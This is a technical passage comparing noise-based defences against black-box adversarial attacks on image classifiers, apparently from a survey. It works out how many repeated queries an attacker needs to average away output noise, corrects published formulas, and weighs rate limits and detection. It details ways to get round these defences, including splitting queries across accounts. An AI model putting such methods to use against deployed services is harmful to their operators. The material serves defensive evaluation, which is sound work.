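Output noise has a mean of zero, so an attacker who repeats the same query many times can average the answers to approximate the true scores. Javeri and colleagues treat this as a basic flaw of random defences, while Aithal and Li reply that the attacker would need far too many answers. Both are right about some attacks, because the number of repeats needed depends on how far the attacker's changes move the scores.

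### How often one comparison goes wrong

Suppose the service adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every logit. The error in the attacker's comparison of two margins then has standard deviation $2\sigma$. If a proposed change really alters the margin by $h$, he misjudges its direction whenever the error has the opposite sign and is larger than $h$. If he sends each image $k$ times and averages the answers, the error shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt k$, and the probability of a wrong judgement is

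$$P_k = \Phi\left(-\frac{|h|\sqrt{k}}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of the standard Gaussian curve that lies below $t$. With $k=1$ this is the ordinary attack. For a change of 0.5 in the logit margin and noise of 1, the formula gives:

| Times he sends each image | Typical error in the comparison | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 44 | 0.30 | 4.9% |
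| 100 | 0.20 | 0.6% |

An attacker needs about $10.8\,\sigma^2/h^2$ repeats to keep the error rate below 5%, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $h$ is the change the attacker is trying to detect. Doubling the noise or halving the change therefore quadruples the number of repeats.

An attack that takes large steps could plausibly change the logit margin by 0.5 at a time. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026), a paper on stopping customers from copying a classifier, reports a median margin of 14.4 for a CIFAR-10 network. An attacker would need 29 successful changes of 0.5 to bring that margin to zero, and would also have to try many changes that fail. Dashtbani and colleagues found that Square Attack needed 115 queries on average against a different CIFAR-10 network with no defence. Sending each query 44 times to average out the noise would bring the total to about 5,000,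 half the usual budget of 10,000. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, the attack would cost about $12.

The attacker can also use fewer queries. Random search compares many proposals with the same current image, so he can measure that image very carefully once and reuse the result. Nearly all the remaining error then comes from measuring the proposal, and 22 repeats are enough instead of 44. He can reduce the number further by dropping proposals early if they look clearly worse.

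Repeated queries matter most in random search, where the attacker must accept or reject each proposal. When the attacker is estimating a gradient, they do better to spend queries on new directions. Measuring 100 directions ten times each leaves the same amount of noise in the final estimate as measuring 1,000 directions once, but the 1,000 directions estimate the gradient more accurately. An attack like NES therefore averages out some of the noise without sending any image twice.

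### The claim that averaging takes too many queries

Aithal and Li accept that repeating the same query is probably the attacker's best countermeasure. For the targeted NES attack described earlier, with slope $a$, probing step $\beta$ and target probability $F_t$, their theorem gives the number of repeats needed to get the sign of the slope right with probability $1-\epsilon$:

$$N = s^2\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{e^{\,s^2-a\beta}-1}\right)^2, \qquad s^2=\frac{2\sigma^2}{F_t^2}$$

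They conclude that with noise of 0.0001 or more on the probabilities, an attacker could not realistically repeat a query enough times to get the right direction even 70% of the time.

This conclusion depends on a correction that the attacker has no reason to make. In the proof, he averages his slope measurements and then subtracts $s^2/\beta$, supposedly to remove a bias. When $s^2$ exceeds $a\beta$, he subtracts more than the slope itself, so his answer tends to have the wrong sign however many queries he sends. With Aithal and Li's typical CIFAR-10 values ($F_t$ and $\beta$ both 0.001, and $a=1$), this happens at any noise level above about 0.00002.

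The correction comes from an approximation that drops squared terms as large as the term it keeps. Under the same assumptions, including those terms halves the correction and reverses its sign. The attacker hardly needs a correction, because the two probabilities in each slope measurement are almost equal. Noise therefore distorts their logarithms by almost the same amount on average, and the distortions nearly cancel.

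Aithal and Li also consider an attacker who averages the scores before taking logarithms, and argue that this would take a similar number of repeats. Their argument requires $\sigma^2$ to be much smaller than $\beta F_t^2$. For the CIFAR-10 values, $\beta F_t^2$ is $10^{-9}$, but noise of 0.0001 gives $\sigma^2=10^{-8}$. The argument therefore fails at the noise levels where they say averaging is hopeless.

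A direct calculation is simpler. Let the attacker average the target's probability itself, and let $\Delta F$ be the true difference between his two images. Two noisy scores enter the comparison, so the error after $k$ repeats is $\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$. It shrinks to the size of the true difference when

$$k = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta F^2}$$

At that point he gets the direction right 84% of the time. The table applies this formula to the mean changes in score that Aithal and Li measured. The second row assumes that the change grows in proportion to the step, and the last row is a hypothetical large change:

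| Case | Change in probability | Repeats at noise 0.01 | Repeats at noise 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, step 0.00001 | 0.00000005 | 80 billion | 8 million |
| ImageNet, step 0.001 | 0.000005 | 8 million | 800 |
| CIFAR-10, step 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Large change | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

The defenders are right about small-step attacks on ImageNet at noise of 0.01, although their theorem is not a good reason to believe it. If the model's output changes by 0.05, the attacker doesn't need to average, because comparing a single pair of queries gives the wrong answer only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

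The CIFAR-10 row averages very unequal cases. The mean change was 0.0002, but the median was only 0.00000003, which would take more than 200 billion repeats to detect at noise of 0.01. For most combinations of image and direction, the change from a small step is therefore too small for an attacker to measure in practice, though a few combinations produce much larger changes.

### Why the length of the step decides the matter

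If the score changes in proportion to the attacker's step, the number of repeated queries needed to average away the noise is inversely proportional to the square of the step size. Aithal and Li answer that the attacker has little control over how much the score changes, and that longer steps give a less accurate estimate of the slope. This is a fair reply for ZOO, which uses steps of 0.0001.

The need to repeat queries to average the noise away does little to stop random search. If each pixel value may change by at most 0.05, a new square in Square Attack can move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other, a distance of 0.1. This is a thousand times ZOO's step, so if the change in output grows in proportion, Square Attack would need a millionth as many repeats, even without counting the effect of changing many pixels at once. A long step also has no drawback for the attacker,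 because random search doesn't need a slope. ZOO's much smaller step would explain why it failed at such low noise in the early tests.

When the noise is added to the probabilities, the number of repeats an attacker needs also depends on how confident the classifier is. For the confident prediction with logits of 8, 1 and 0, lowering the top logit by 0.5 reduces the probability margin by only 0.0014. With noise of 0.01, the attacker then needs more than 550 repeats to keep the error rate below 5%. For the cat photograph, the same change reduces the margin by 0.21, and one answer is enough. When noise of 1 is added to the logits instead, the attacker needs 44 repeats in both cases.

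### An error that remains on average

In *Output Randomization*, Park and colleagues make a different argument. They say that the noise leaves an error in the attacker's gradient even on average, in which case no number of repeats would remove it. Their attacker uses the loss $\log(p_c/p_o)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the correct class and $p_o$ that of its strongest rival. The logarithm is a curved function, so the average logarithm of a noisy number is lower than the logarithm of the true number. For small noise,

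$$\mathbb{E}\log(p+\varepsilon) \approx \log p - \frac{\sigma^2}{2p^2}$$

and the average loss becomes

$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_o} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{p_o^2}-\frac{1}{p_c^2}\right)$$

The second term is the bias. It differs slightly between the two images the attacker compares, so it does not cancel completely when he calculates a slope.

For the cat photograph and noise of 0.01, the bias is 0.0006, compared with a true loss of 1.0. The bias also tends to move in the same direction as the true loss. When the attacker lowers the probability of cat and raises that of dog, both fall, so the slope he measures is slightly too steep. The small-noise formula fails when the noise is as large as the probabilities. If a rival class has a probability of 0.0003, noise of 0.01 often makes it negative, and a negative number has no logarithm.

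The attacker can reduce the bias from taking logarithms of noisy probabilities by averaging the probabilities first. The average of $k$ answers has noise variance $\sigma^2/k$, so the bias also shrinks by a factor of $k$. He could also compare the probabilities directly, which avoids this bias.

Whether the attacker should average first or take logarithms first depends on where the service adds the noise. If it adds noise to the logits and returns probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio between two returned probabilities equals the noisy difference between their logits, so the attacker should take logarithms before averaging. With many classes, the attacker should also average each class's score across answers before picking the strongest rival. Picking the highest rival in each answer will often select a class that ranked highest only because of the noise. Among 999 equally strong rivals,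 noise would raise the highest one by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

The service can create a bias that averaging does not remove, even unintentionally. The correction for negative probabilities that Aithal and Li use has this effect. With a true probability of 0.001 and noise of 0.01, when the true probability changes, the long-run average of the returned values changes by only 8% as much. The change is still in the right direction, but the attacker needs nearly 60 times as many repeats to detect it.

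### Early tests of averaging

Both of the groups that first proposed output noise tried averaging and reported that the defence survived. Aithal and Li used targeted AutoZOOM attacks, in which the attacker repeated his queries and averaged each slope. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Repeats | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.1% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 45.6% | 24.0% |
| 100 | 58.7% | 27.5% |
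| 1,000 | 54.3% | 29.7% |

On MNIST, averaging over a thousand repeats raised the attack's success rate from 37.3% to 48.3% at the lower noise level and from 15.2% to 22.7% at the higher one. These are small gains for so many queries. But the attacker averaged slopes calculated from the logarithms of noisy, corrected probabilities, which is a poor way to recover the true scores. The attacker also used a small-step attack, for which averaging takes many queries anyway.

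In a second, milder test on ImageNet, with noise of 0.0001, they doubled the number of queries used for each gradient estimate from 50 to 100. The success rate of NES fell from 20.0% to 15.8%, and that of P-RGF, which also uses a substitute model, fell from 60.0% to 57.9%. Doubling the queries reduces the noise by only 29%, so this is weak evidence about how a determined attacker would fare.

The experiments in *Output Randomization* contradict the paper's argument that an error always remains. Averaging let the ZOO attack succeed on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 1, when Park and colleagues ran it with a Newton solver. Averaging 10, 50 or 100 answers did not help the standard version of ZOO, which uses an optimiser called Adam to turn estimated slopes into changes to the image. Park and colleagues suspect Adam fails because it makes smaller changes to the image. They expect more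 repeats would help the standard attack, but they lacked the computing power to check.

A further check used the Carlini-Wagner attack, in which the attacker has the weights but works through the noisy outputs. Averaging a few outputs was enough to overcome the noise. This attacker computes true gradients instead of estimating them from tiny steps, so it avoids the magnification of noise that makes ZOO so fragile.

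### A direct comparison of output and input noise

The most informative test comes from Dashtbani and colleagues, who ran the averaging version of Square Attack against noise in all three places as well as against Random Logit Scaling. The target was again a CIFAR-10 classifier (ResNet-18). The output noise was on the logits, and Javeri and colleagues give its standard deviation as 1 for the same setting. The table shows the attack's success rate by the number of answers averaged:

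| Defence | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output noise, 1 | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% | 94.9% | 91.4% | 84.9% |
| Feature noise, 2.5 | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |

The attack's success rates against the four defences start within about 2 points of each other, so the increases are easy to compare. Averaging ten answers per step raised the success rate by 13 points against output noise and by 26 points against input noise of 0.01. In this test, the attacker averaged away input noise at least as easily as output noise, so if averaging is a reason to reject output noise, it is also a reason to reject input noise.

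A plausible explanation is that the average of many answers under input noise approaches the average score of slightly noisy copies of the image. With noise of 0.01, those copies are so similar to the original that this average is almost as useful to the attacker as the true score. Stronger noise makes the copies less similar, which may be why noise of 0.02 was a better defence when the attacker averaged five or ten answers.

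The figures for 25 answers and above come from a separate test on 1,000 images, whereas the first three columns cover 2,000, so the jump between 10 and 25 is not part of a single curve. The decline at 100 answers is probably due to the limit of 10,000 queries. An attacker who averages 100 answers per step can take only 100 steps, fewer than the 115 queries that Square Attack needed on average against the same network without a defence. An attacker does best with enough repeats to make most decisions correctly and enough steps left to finish.

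Averaging ten answers per step took about 40 times as many queries as using one, but the noise did not come close to stopping the attacks. Against output noise, successful attacks used a mean of 56 queries with one answer per step and 2,380 with ten. Against input noise of 0.01, the mean rose from 48 to 1,829.

These results cover a single attack on one CIFAR-10 network. On ImageNet, Javeri and colleagues tested averaging only against defences that reshape the scores. Square Attack's large steps should make averaging practical on ImageNet too, but the number of repeats needed against output noise is less certain.

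### Giving the same image the same noise

If a service derives the noise from a hash of the image file, it returns the same answer every time that file is submitted, so averaging the answers doesn't remove the noise. The calculation should also include a secret key, because otherwise an attacker could compute the noise and subtract it. Storing each answer and reusing it for the same file also prevents averaging for as long as the service keeps the record, but it uses some memory.

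Even if the noise is fixed for each image, changing one pixel value gives the attacker a new draw. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are about 6,000 ways to change one value by a single level out of 255, and millions of ways to do this to two of them. Based on the average change in score that Aithal and Li measured on CIFAR-10, one such change should move a probability by no more than about 0.0004. With noise of 0.01, averaging these near copies therefore works practically as well as averaging repeated queries of the same image with fresh noise. Fixing the noise would also make no difference to an attack like NES, which sends a different image with every query.

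The service could respond by rounding the image before it computes the noise, so that near copies share the same draw. This creates a worse problem, because identical noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one image's score from the other's, and he can measure the slope between them as if the service had no defence. Small-step attacks, which output noise stops best, would work again. The defender therefore has to let the attacker either average away the noise across neighbouring images or cancel it by subtraction.

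A compromise is noise that varies gradually from one image to the next. This noise would distort the scores in a smooth, fixed way that an attacker might learn. Ullah and Khojasteh warn of this in model copying, where attackers have trained programs to undo defences that always distort an answer in the same way. Noise generated from a secret key and an exact hash of the file has no such pattern to learn.

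Fixed noise can also make a chance error permanent. Suppose an attacker has brought an image close to the boundary, where noise swaps the top two classes in 36% of answers, and the service takes the label from the noisy scores. The attacker can try slightly different versions until one gets the wrong label, which takes about three attempts on average, and the service will then mislabel that file every time. If the noise mislabels an ordinary user's image, sending it again will not help. Taking the label from the clean scores prevents these errors.

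### Limiting and detecting repeated queries

If the service can't make repeated queries useless, it can try to make them harder by limiting how many queries each customer sends. This hinders an attacker who averages more than one who doesn't, because averaging raises the number of queries he needs from 115 to thousands. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would stretch the 5,000-query attack on CIFAR-10 over five days, but it would also restrict honest customers with many images to classify.

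An attacker can get around a per-account query limit by opening more accounts. Ullah and Khojasteh cite a campaign to copy Anthropic's language model Claude, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges. The average was under 700 per account, so a limit of 1,000 each might not have stopped it. The same number of queries would be enough for about 3,000 attacks that average away the noise, at 5,000 queries each.

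Detection looks more promising against adversarial attacks than against model copying. Someone copying a model can send a varied stream of ordinary images, which Ullah and Khojasteh argue makes monitoring futile. An attacker who averages out the noise has to send thousands of versions of one picture. Noise and detection could therefore work well together, since noise forces the attacker to send many more of the similar queries that a detector is designed to catch.

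The detector has to recognise near copies as well as exact ones and compare queries across accounts, or the attacker will split the copies between accounts. It must also avoid flagging honest customers who send similar pictures, such as successive frames of a video. The attacker can disguise copies by shifting or rotating them slightly, but this alters the true score much more than changing one pixel does. Aithal and Li point out that averaging over transformed images adds a second source of error to the noise. Forcing the attacker to disguise copies therefore makes averaging less accurate, even when the detector fails to catch the attacker.

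## Why output noise can cost accuracy without making the classifier more robust

Noise that is large enough to mislead an attacker can also put the wrong class first in an ordinary user's answer. How often this happens depends on how far the top class leads and how many other classes are close behind. The noise hides the service's scores, but it does not make the classifier more robust, because the wrong label is still the most common answer for every adversarial image.

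### How often noise changes the label

Let the top class lead a rival by $\Delta$, and let the service add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to both scores. The rival overtakes if its noise exceeds the top class's noise by more than $\Delta$. The difference between the two noises has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the chance of this is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

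where $\Phi(t)$ is again the share of the standard Gaussian curve below $t$. The formula works for logits and for probabilities, provided that $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are on the same scale. In the cat photograph, dog trails by 1 logit and ship by 3. With logit noise of 1, dog scores higher than cat in 24% of answers and ship does so in 1.7%. At a gap of 5 the chance is only 0.02%.

Each extra rival gets another chance to overtake. The table shows how often at least one rival comes out ahead when all of them trail by the same gap and the noise is 1:

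| Gap | 1 rival | 9 rivals | 999 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 66% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 10% | 59% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.17% | 5% |

A defender can get a quick upper limit by adding up the chances for the separate rivals. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) uses such a sum for a different purpose. In PATE, many "teacher" models vote on a label, and the system adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts so that nobody can tell what a single training example contributed. The chance that the noise changes the winner is at most

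$$\frac12\sum_i \operatorname{erfc}\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the winner's lead over class $i$. The complementary error function, erfc, is another way of writing the Gaussian tail, so each term equals $\Phi(-\Delta_i/(\sigma\sqrt2))$. For 999 rivals at a gap of 5 the sum is 20%, four times the true figure. The sum counts the same accident many times, because one unlucky draw for the top class lets several rivals past at once.

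The highest noise draw among the other classes rises slowly with the number of classes. It averages about $1.5\sigma$ with 10 classes and about $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000. In *Output Randomization*, Park and colleagues prove that with $K$ classes the highest draw grows at least in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln K}$.

The 999 lower-ranked ImageNet classes seldom have equal logits. If the top class led each of them by 5, its probability would be only 13%, compared with 94% if there were nine others. Their probabilities, however, are often nearly equal, because most are near zero. When the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the probabilities, it will typically lift one of these classes to about 0.3. If the top class has a probability of 0.4 and the others share the rest equally, some other class comes first in 24% of answers, compared with about 6% when there are ten classes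 in total. The ImageNet user also gets a worse kind of mistake, since the winning class probably has nothing to do with the picture.

Some changed labels cost little accuracy, because the original label may have been wrong. Take a well-calibrated classifier that gives cat 60% and dog 40%. Over many such images, replacing "cat" with "dog" lowers accuracy by 20 points, not 100. When only two classes compete, the average loss is therefore the probability margin $m$ multiplied by the chance of a swap:

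$$m\,\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

For noise of 0.1, this is at most 0.024 at any margin. Images with small margins often change label but lose little accuracy as a result, while images with large margins rarely change. This helps explain why Aithal and Li found almost no loss of accuracy on datasets with ten classes. For images like those in the ImageNet example above, the loss would be about 9 points.

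In their 2022 paper, Aithal and Li derived a formula for accuracy under noise, but it greatly overstates the loss of accuracy. They calculate the runner-up's score by subtracting all the other scores from 1. This works for the clean probabilities, but they no longer add up to 1 once separate noise is added to each. The subtraction then includes the noise of a thousand classes in what should be a comparison of individual scores. With noise of 0.1, the formula implies that a class with a probability of 0.9 will not be ranked first in 39% of answers, while direct calculation gives less than one in a million. The accuracy they measured, which fell by at most about 5 points on ImageNet, is a much better guide.

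### A formula that allows too much noise

A defender may prefer to work backwards, by choosing an acceptable chance of a changed label and calculating how much noise it permits. For a chance $K$ and one rival at distance $\Delta$, the answer is

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\left|\Phi^{-1}(K)\right|}$$

Park and colleagues give a different rule:

$$\sigma^2 = -\frac{\Delta}{2\,\Phi^{-1}(K)}$$

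Their derivation divides the gap by the sum of the two noise variances, but it should divide by the square root of that sum. Dividing a score by a variance gives a result that depends on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all the scores and all the noise by ten would change the predicted error rate, even though it could not change any label.

For the cat photograph, with a probability margin of 0.446 and an acceptable error rate of 1%, their rule allows noise of 0.31. The correct limit is 0.136. At 0.31, dog would overtake cat in about 15% of answers. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so on probabilities the rule allows too much noise for every error rate below 16%. On logits it can allow too little. For a gap of 10 and an error rate of 1%, it allows noise of about 1.5 when 3.0 would be acceptable.

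The mistake would matter to an operator who used the formula to set the noise for a real service. It does not undermine the experiments, which used fixed noise levels and measured accuracy directly.

If the service applies the corrected rule separately to each answer, confident answers get the most noise and uncertain answers the least, so the scores become more exact as the attacker approaches the boundary. The attacker can also work out the margin from the spread of repeated answers, because the rule makes the spread a fixed multiple of the margin. Boundary Defense instead adds heavy noise to uncertain answers, which gives some users the wrong label. A defender who sets the noise by the margin therefore has to choose between protecting these users from wrong labels and obstructing the attacker at the boundary.

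### The most common label stays the same

The service could recover the lost accuracy by drawing the noise many times for each query and returning the label that most often scores highest. But this gives the same labels as the undefended classifier, so all of that classifier's adversarial examples still work.

The class with the highest true score is still the most likely to win after noise is added. Suppose class $i$ has a higher true score than class $j$, and a draw of the noise makes $j$ win. If the noise of $i$ and $j$ is swapped, $i$ wins, because it gets the noise that was enough for $j$ and starts from a higher score. The two draws are equally likely because the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every class, whether or not that distribution is Gaussian. Each draw in which $j$ wins therefore has an equally likely counterpart in which $i$ wins, so $j$ can't be the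 more likely winner.

The class most likely to come first may do so in only a minority of answers. With 999 other classes at a gap of 1, the top class comes first in only 2% of answers, but each of the others does so in about 0.1%. Counting the answers over enough draws therefore still identifies the class that the undefended classifier would have chosen.

When the leading class has the same lead, output noise corrects errors on adversarial images at the same rate as it creates errors on ordinary ones. Suppose an attacker has altered a cat photograph so that dog leads cat by 3 logits and no other class is close. If the service adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each logit, it returns "cat" in 1.7% of answers. For an ordinary cat photograph on which cat leads dog by 3 logits, the same noise makes it return "dog" in 1.7% of answers.

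Noise does hinder an attacker who stops as soon as the noise-free label changes. If dog leads by 0.1 logits, the service still answers "cat" 47% of the time. To get the wrong label in 95% of answers, the attacker needs a lead of about $2.3\sigma$. On the other side of the boundary, users get the wrong label in more than 5% of answers whenever the true class leads by less than $2.3\sigma$. The noise makes labels unreliable in a band around the boundary but does not move the boundary. An attacker who has not used up the permitted change to the image can continue past the band. An experiment that ends each attack at the boundary and then counts noisy labels will show a gain in robustness that would disappear if the attacks continued slightly further.

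Input noise produces a different classifier, because each noisy copy is a different image. Suppose the classifier labels every image along some line as a cat, except in a thin strip between 0.10 and 0.12, where dog leads by 3 logits. The attacker moves the photograph to 0.11. If the service adds input noise of 0.25 along the line, only about 3% of the copies fall inside the strip, so a vote over them returns "cat". If it adds noise of 1 to the logits instead, every draw starts with dog 3 logits ahead, so the vote returns "dog".

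The same vote would also mislabel any real dogs in the strip, which is one reason randomised smoothing loses accuracy. But a defence can remove adversarial examples only if it changes the most common label for some inputs, and independent output noise doesn't change that label for any input.

### Why output noise carries no guarantee

Output noise therefore cannot guarantee any robustness that the undefended classifier lacks. The most common label under noise is the same label the undefended classifier gives, so any proof that it stays the same under a given change to the image applies to both.

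*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) shows what is required to guarantee robustness using noise. Differential privacy limits how much one record in a database can affect the distribution of a randomised answer. The paper's method, PixelDP, treats an image's pixels as the records. It adds noise at one layer of the network, averages the resulting scores over many runs, and picks the class with the highest average.

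The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity $S$ of the layers before it, which is the most their output can change per unit of change in the image. For changes of Euclidean length up to $r$, the Gaussian version uses

$$\sigma = \frac{S\,r}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}, \qquad \varepsilon \le 1$$

The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ then limit the attacker's influence. If a class has an expected score of $y$ on one image, its expected score on the other is at most $e^{\varepsilon}y+\delta$. The label is safe if the top class's expected score is greater than

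$$e^{2\varepsilon}\,y_{\text{rival}} + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

for the strongest rival. The service has to estimate the expected scores from repeated runs, so it also allows for the sampling error.

If the service adds noise to the pixels, the sensitivity is exactly 1 for any network, because no layer comes before the noise. If it adds noise after the first layer, it can calculate the sensitivity from that layer's weights. For noise added deeper in the network, it has to multiply the bounds of successive layers, and the combined bound gets looser with each layer. Batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers, does not seem to permit such bounds. The paper therefore recommends adding the noise early and letting the guarantee carry through to the output.

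Output noise is added after every layer, so the bound on how much the network can amplify a change to the input has to cover all the layers. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the combined bound would be about a million, even if the amplification for real images were always far smaller.

A defender who did have a good bound would not need the noise. If the vector of scores changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance, the gap between two scores changes by at most $\sqrt2\,S$, and the label cannot change within a distance of

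$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,S}$$

where $m$ is the margin. For the cat photograph, with a probability margin of 0.446 and a sensitivity of 1, this distance is 0.315. With output noise of 0.1 on the probabilities, the PixelDP condition certifies only about 0.016 for the same photograph, even if the service knows the expected scores exactly. In this case the noise gives a guarantee 20 times weaker than the bound alone.

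Training can also undo a guarantee that depends on noise inside the network. The PixelDP paper warns that unconstrained training increases the values reaching the noise layer until the noise is small by comparison. PixelDP prevents this by holding the sensitivity of the earlier layers constant during training. Park and colleagues set no such constraint when they trained with noisy outputs, and the logits grew in proportion to the noise.

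### Attackers who never use the scores

Output noise does nothing against an attacker who has the weights, and little against a transfer attacker, who may send the service only the finished image. If the image gives the wrong class a lead of 3 logits, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit corrects the answer only 1.7% of the time. Adversarial images that attackers found before the operator added the noise also still work.

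As with input noise, this attacker can benefit from repeated attempts if the service takes the label from the noisy scores. A transferred image on which the true class still leads by 1 logit would fail every time against the undefended classifier. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each logit, it is misclassified after about four attempts on average.

Defenders can accept these limits and still want to add noise. Chen and colleagues make the best case for it, although their own defence reshapes the scores without noise. They distinguish removing adversarial examples near each image from stopping attacks that outsiders can realistically carry out. Adversarial training, the standard method for the first aim, can lower accuracy on ImageNet by more than 10 points. They argue that a service can pursue the second aim by changing only the scores. They set aside attacks that use pre-trained substitute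 models because these would require access to the service's training data.

The distinction between the two aims is sound, but the last assumption is too favourable to the defender. QueryNet, an attack that Chen and colleagues tested, trains its substitute models on the service's answers. The second aim also depends on the weights staying secret for as long as the model is in use. Output noise is therefore a reasonable way to make score-based attacks harder, but it is not a replacement for adversarial training when an attacker could obtain a copy of the model or a similar one.

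### Restoring the original label

The simplest way to avoid wrong labels is to restore the original top class after adding the noise. Aithal and Li did this in their 2021 tests of score-based attacks. Whenever another class scored higher, they kept adding positive random amounts to the original top class's score until it was the highest again. Accuracy then stays the same at any noise level.

But restoring the label leaves no defence against an attacker who sees only labels, because every label is the undefended classifier's label. Aithal and Li did not restore the label when they tested label-only attacks. The table shows the success rates (%) of two targeted label-only attacks, OPT and Sign-OPT. If the service restored the label, the rates in the first column would apply at every noise level.

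| Dataset and attack | No noise, or label restored | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, OPT | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| MNIST, Sign-OPT | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, OPT | 81 | 25 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT | 81 | 7 | 4 |

Their two sets of results therefore describe two different defences, and no single service has the full advantages of both. One keeps every label and hinders score-based attacks, while the other hinders label-only attacks but sometimes gives users the wrong label.

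The loss of accuracy depends on the noise level and the number of classes. With noise of 0.01, or with only ten classes, the loss is small enough that a service could leave the labels noisy to hinder label-only attackers. With noise of 0.1 on every ImageNet answer, the operator has to choose between preserving accuracy and hindering those attackers, unless the service adds noise only to uncertain answers, as Boundary Defense does.

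Restoring the label also lets a score-based attacker see exactly when he has crossed the decision boundary, because the noise can no longer change the top class. He can then ignore the other scores and switch to a label-only attack, so noise with restored labels cannot force him to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs. That can still be a large increase, since Ilyas and colleagues typically needed over 200 times as many queries when they saw only labels.

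The repair also helps the defender in one way, because the reported lead can no longer be negative and so the noise no longer averages to zero. In a simpler repair with two classes, the service swaps their scores whenever the wrong one is ahead. If the noise would have changed the label with probability $P$, the average reported lead changes only $1-2P$ times as fast as the true lead. At a lead of 1 with noise of 1, that is 52% of the true slope, and at the boundary it is zero. An attacker who averages the answers will therefore see the scores level off near the boundary, although the exact labels partly make up for the lost information.

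A service could also decline to answer when the lead is small. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* describes a version that returns no label unless the noisy count for the leading class reaches a threshold, usually between 60% and 80% of the teachers. This works for PATE because it only needs labels to train another model, which can do without the unclear examples. But a customer who has sent a photograph wants an answer, and an attacker would learn from a refusal that he was near a boundary.

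### What noise does to the scores

Noise can make the scores less accurate even when the label stays the same, and some users need accurate scores. Dashtbani and colleagues mention systems that detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs typically produce a small gap between the top two classes. Suppose a system raises an alarm whenever the gap is below 3 logits. With logit noise of 1, an ordinary image with a gap of 4 would set off a false alarm about 24% of the time.

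They measured this kind of damage on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a ResNet-18 classifier. For each image they took the Euclidean length of the difference between the original and the defended probabilities, which can be at most 1.414. They also measured the average calibration error, which is the typical gap between the stated confidence and the actual accuracy:

| Defence | Average change | Largest change | Calibration error |
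|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.68% |
| Output noise on the logits, 1 | 0.024 | 1.075 | 2.63% |
| Feature noise, 2.5 | 0.028 | 1.190 | 2.67% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.033 | 1.354 | 3.02% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 0.087 | 1.413 | 4.54% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.022 | 0.680 | 4.01% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.791 | 4.48% |

Output noise distorts the probabilities less on average than input noise or feature noise, and it leaves calibration practically unchanged. Its calibration error ranged from 2.57% to 2.82% over five runs, so the apparent improvement on the undefended classifier is within the normal variation. The result is more credible because Dashtbani and colleagues were promoting a different defence, Random Logit Scaling. That defence had the smallest average distortion only at its narrower setting and was clearly worse calibrated.

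The average is low because a good CIFAR-10 classifier is very confident about most images, and logit noise with a standard deviation of 1 barely changes the softmax output when the top class leads by 8 or more. The noise mainly affects the few uncertain images. For the cat photograph, the classifier without noise gives cat 73% of the combined probability of cat and dog. With noise, that share falls between 40% and 92% in about two thirds of answers. The confidence is therefore least reliable on the images where a user most needs it to decide whether a person should check them.

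The largest changes from output noise and input noise also differ in kind. The largest from output noise, 1.075, corresponds to moving 76 percentage points of probability from one class to another. This could turn 88% cat and 12% dog into the reverse, which requires the gap between the two logits to shift by about 4, or almost three standard deviations of the noise in that gap. Such a draw is rare, but unsurprising over 10,000 images. Input noise of 0.02 produced a change of 1.413, which means the network went from near certainty in one class to near certainty in another. Output noise of 1 is very unlikely to do this because the noise alone would have to overcome a large logit lead, whereas input noise can change the image into one that the network confidently classifies differently.

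These figures apply to noise on the logits. Noise on the probabilities affects confident answers as much as uncertain ones. Noise of 0.01 on each of ten probabilities typically moves the list by a distance of 0.03, which is similar to the average for output noise in the table. The same noise on each of 1,000 probabilities moves the list by about 0.32, even if the label hardly ever changes.

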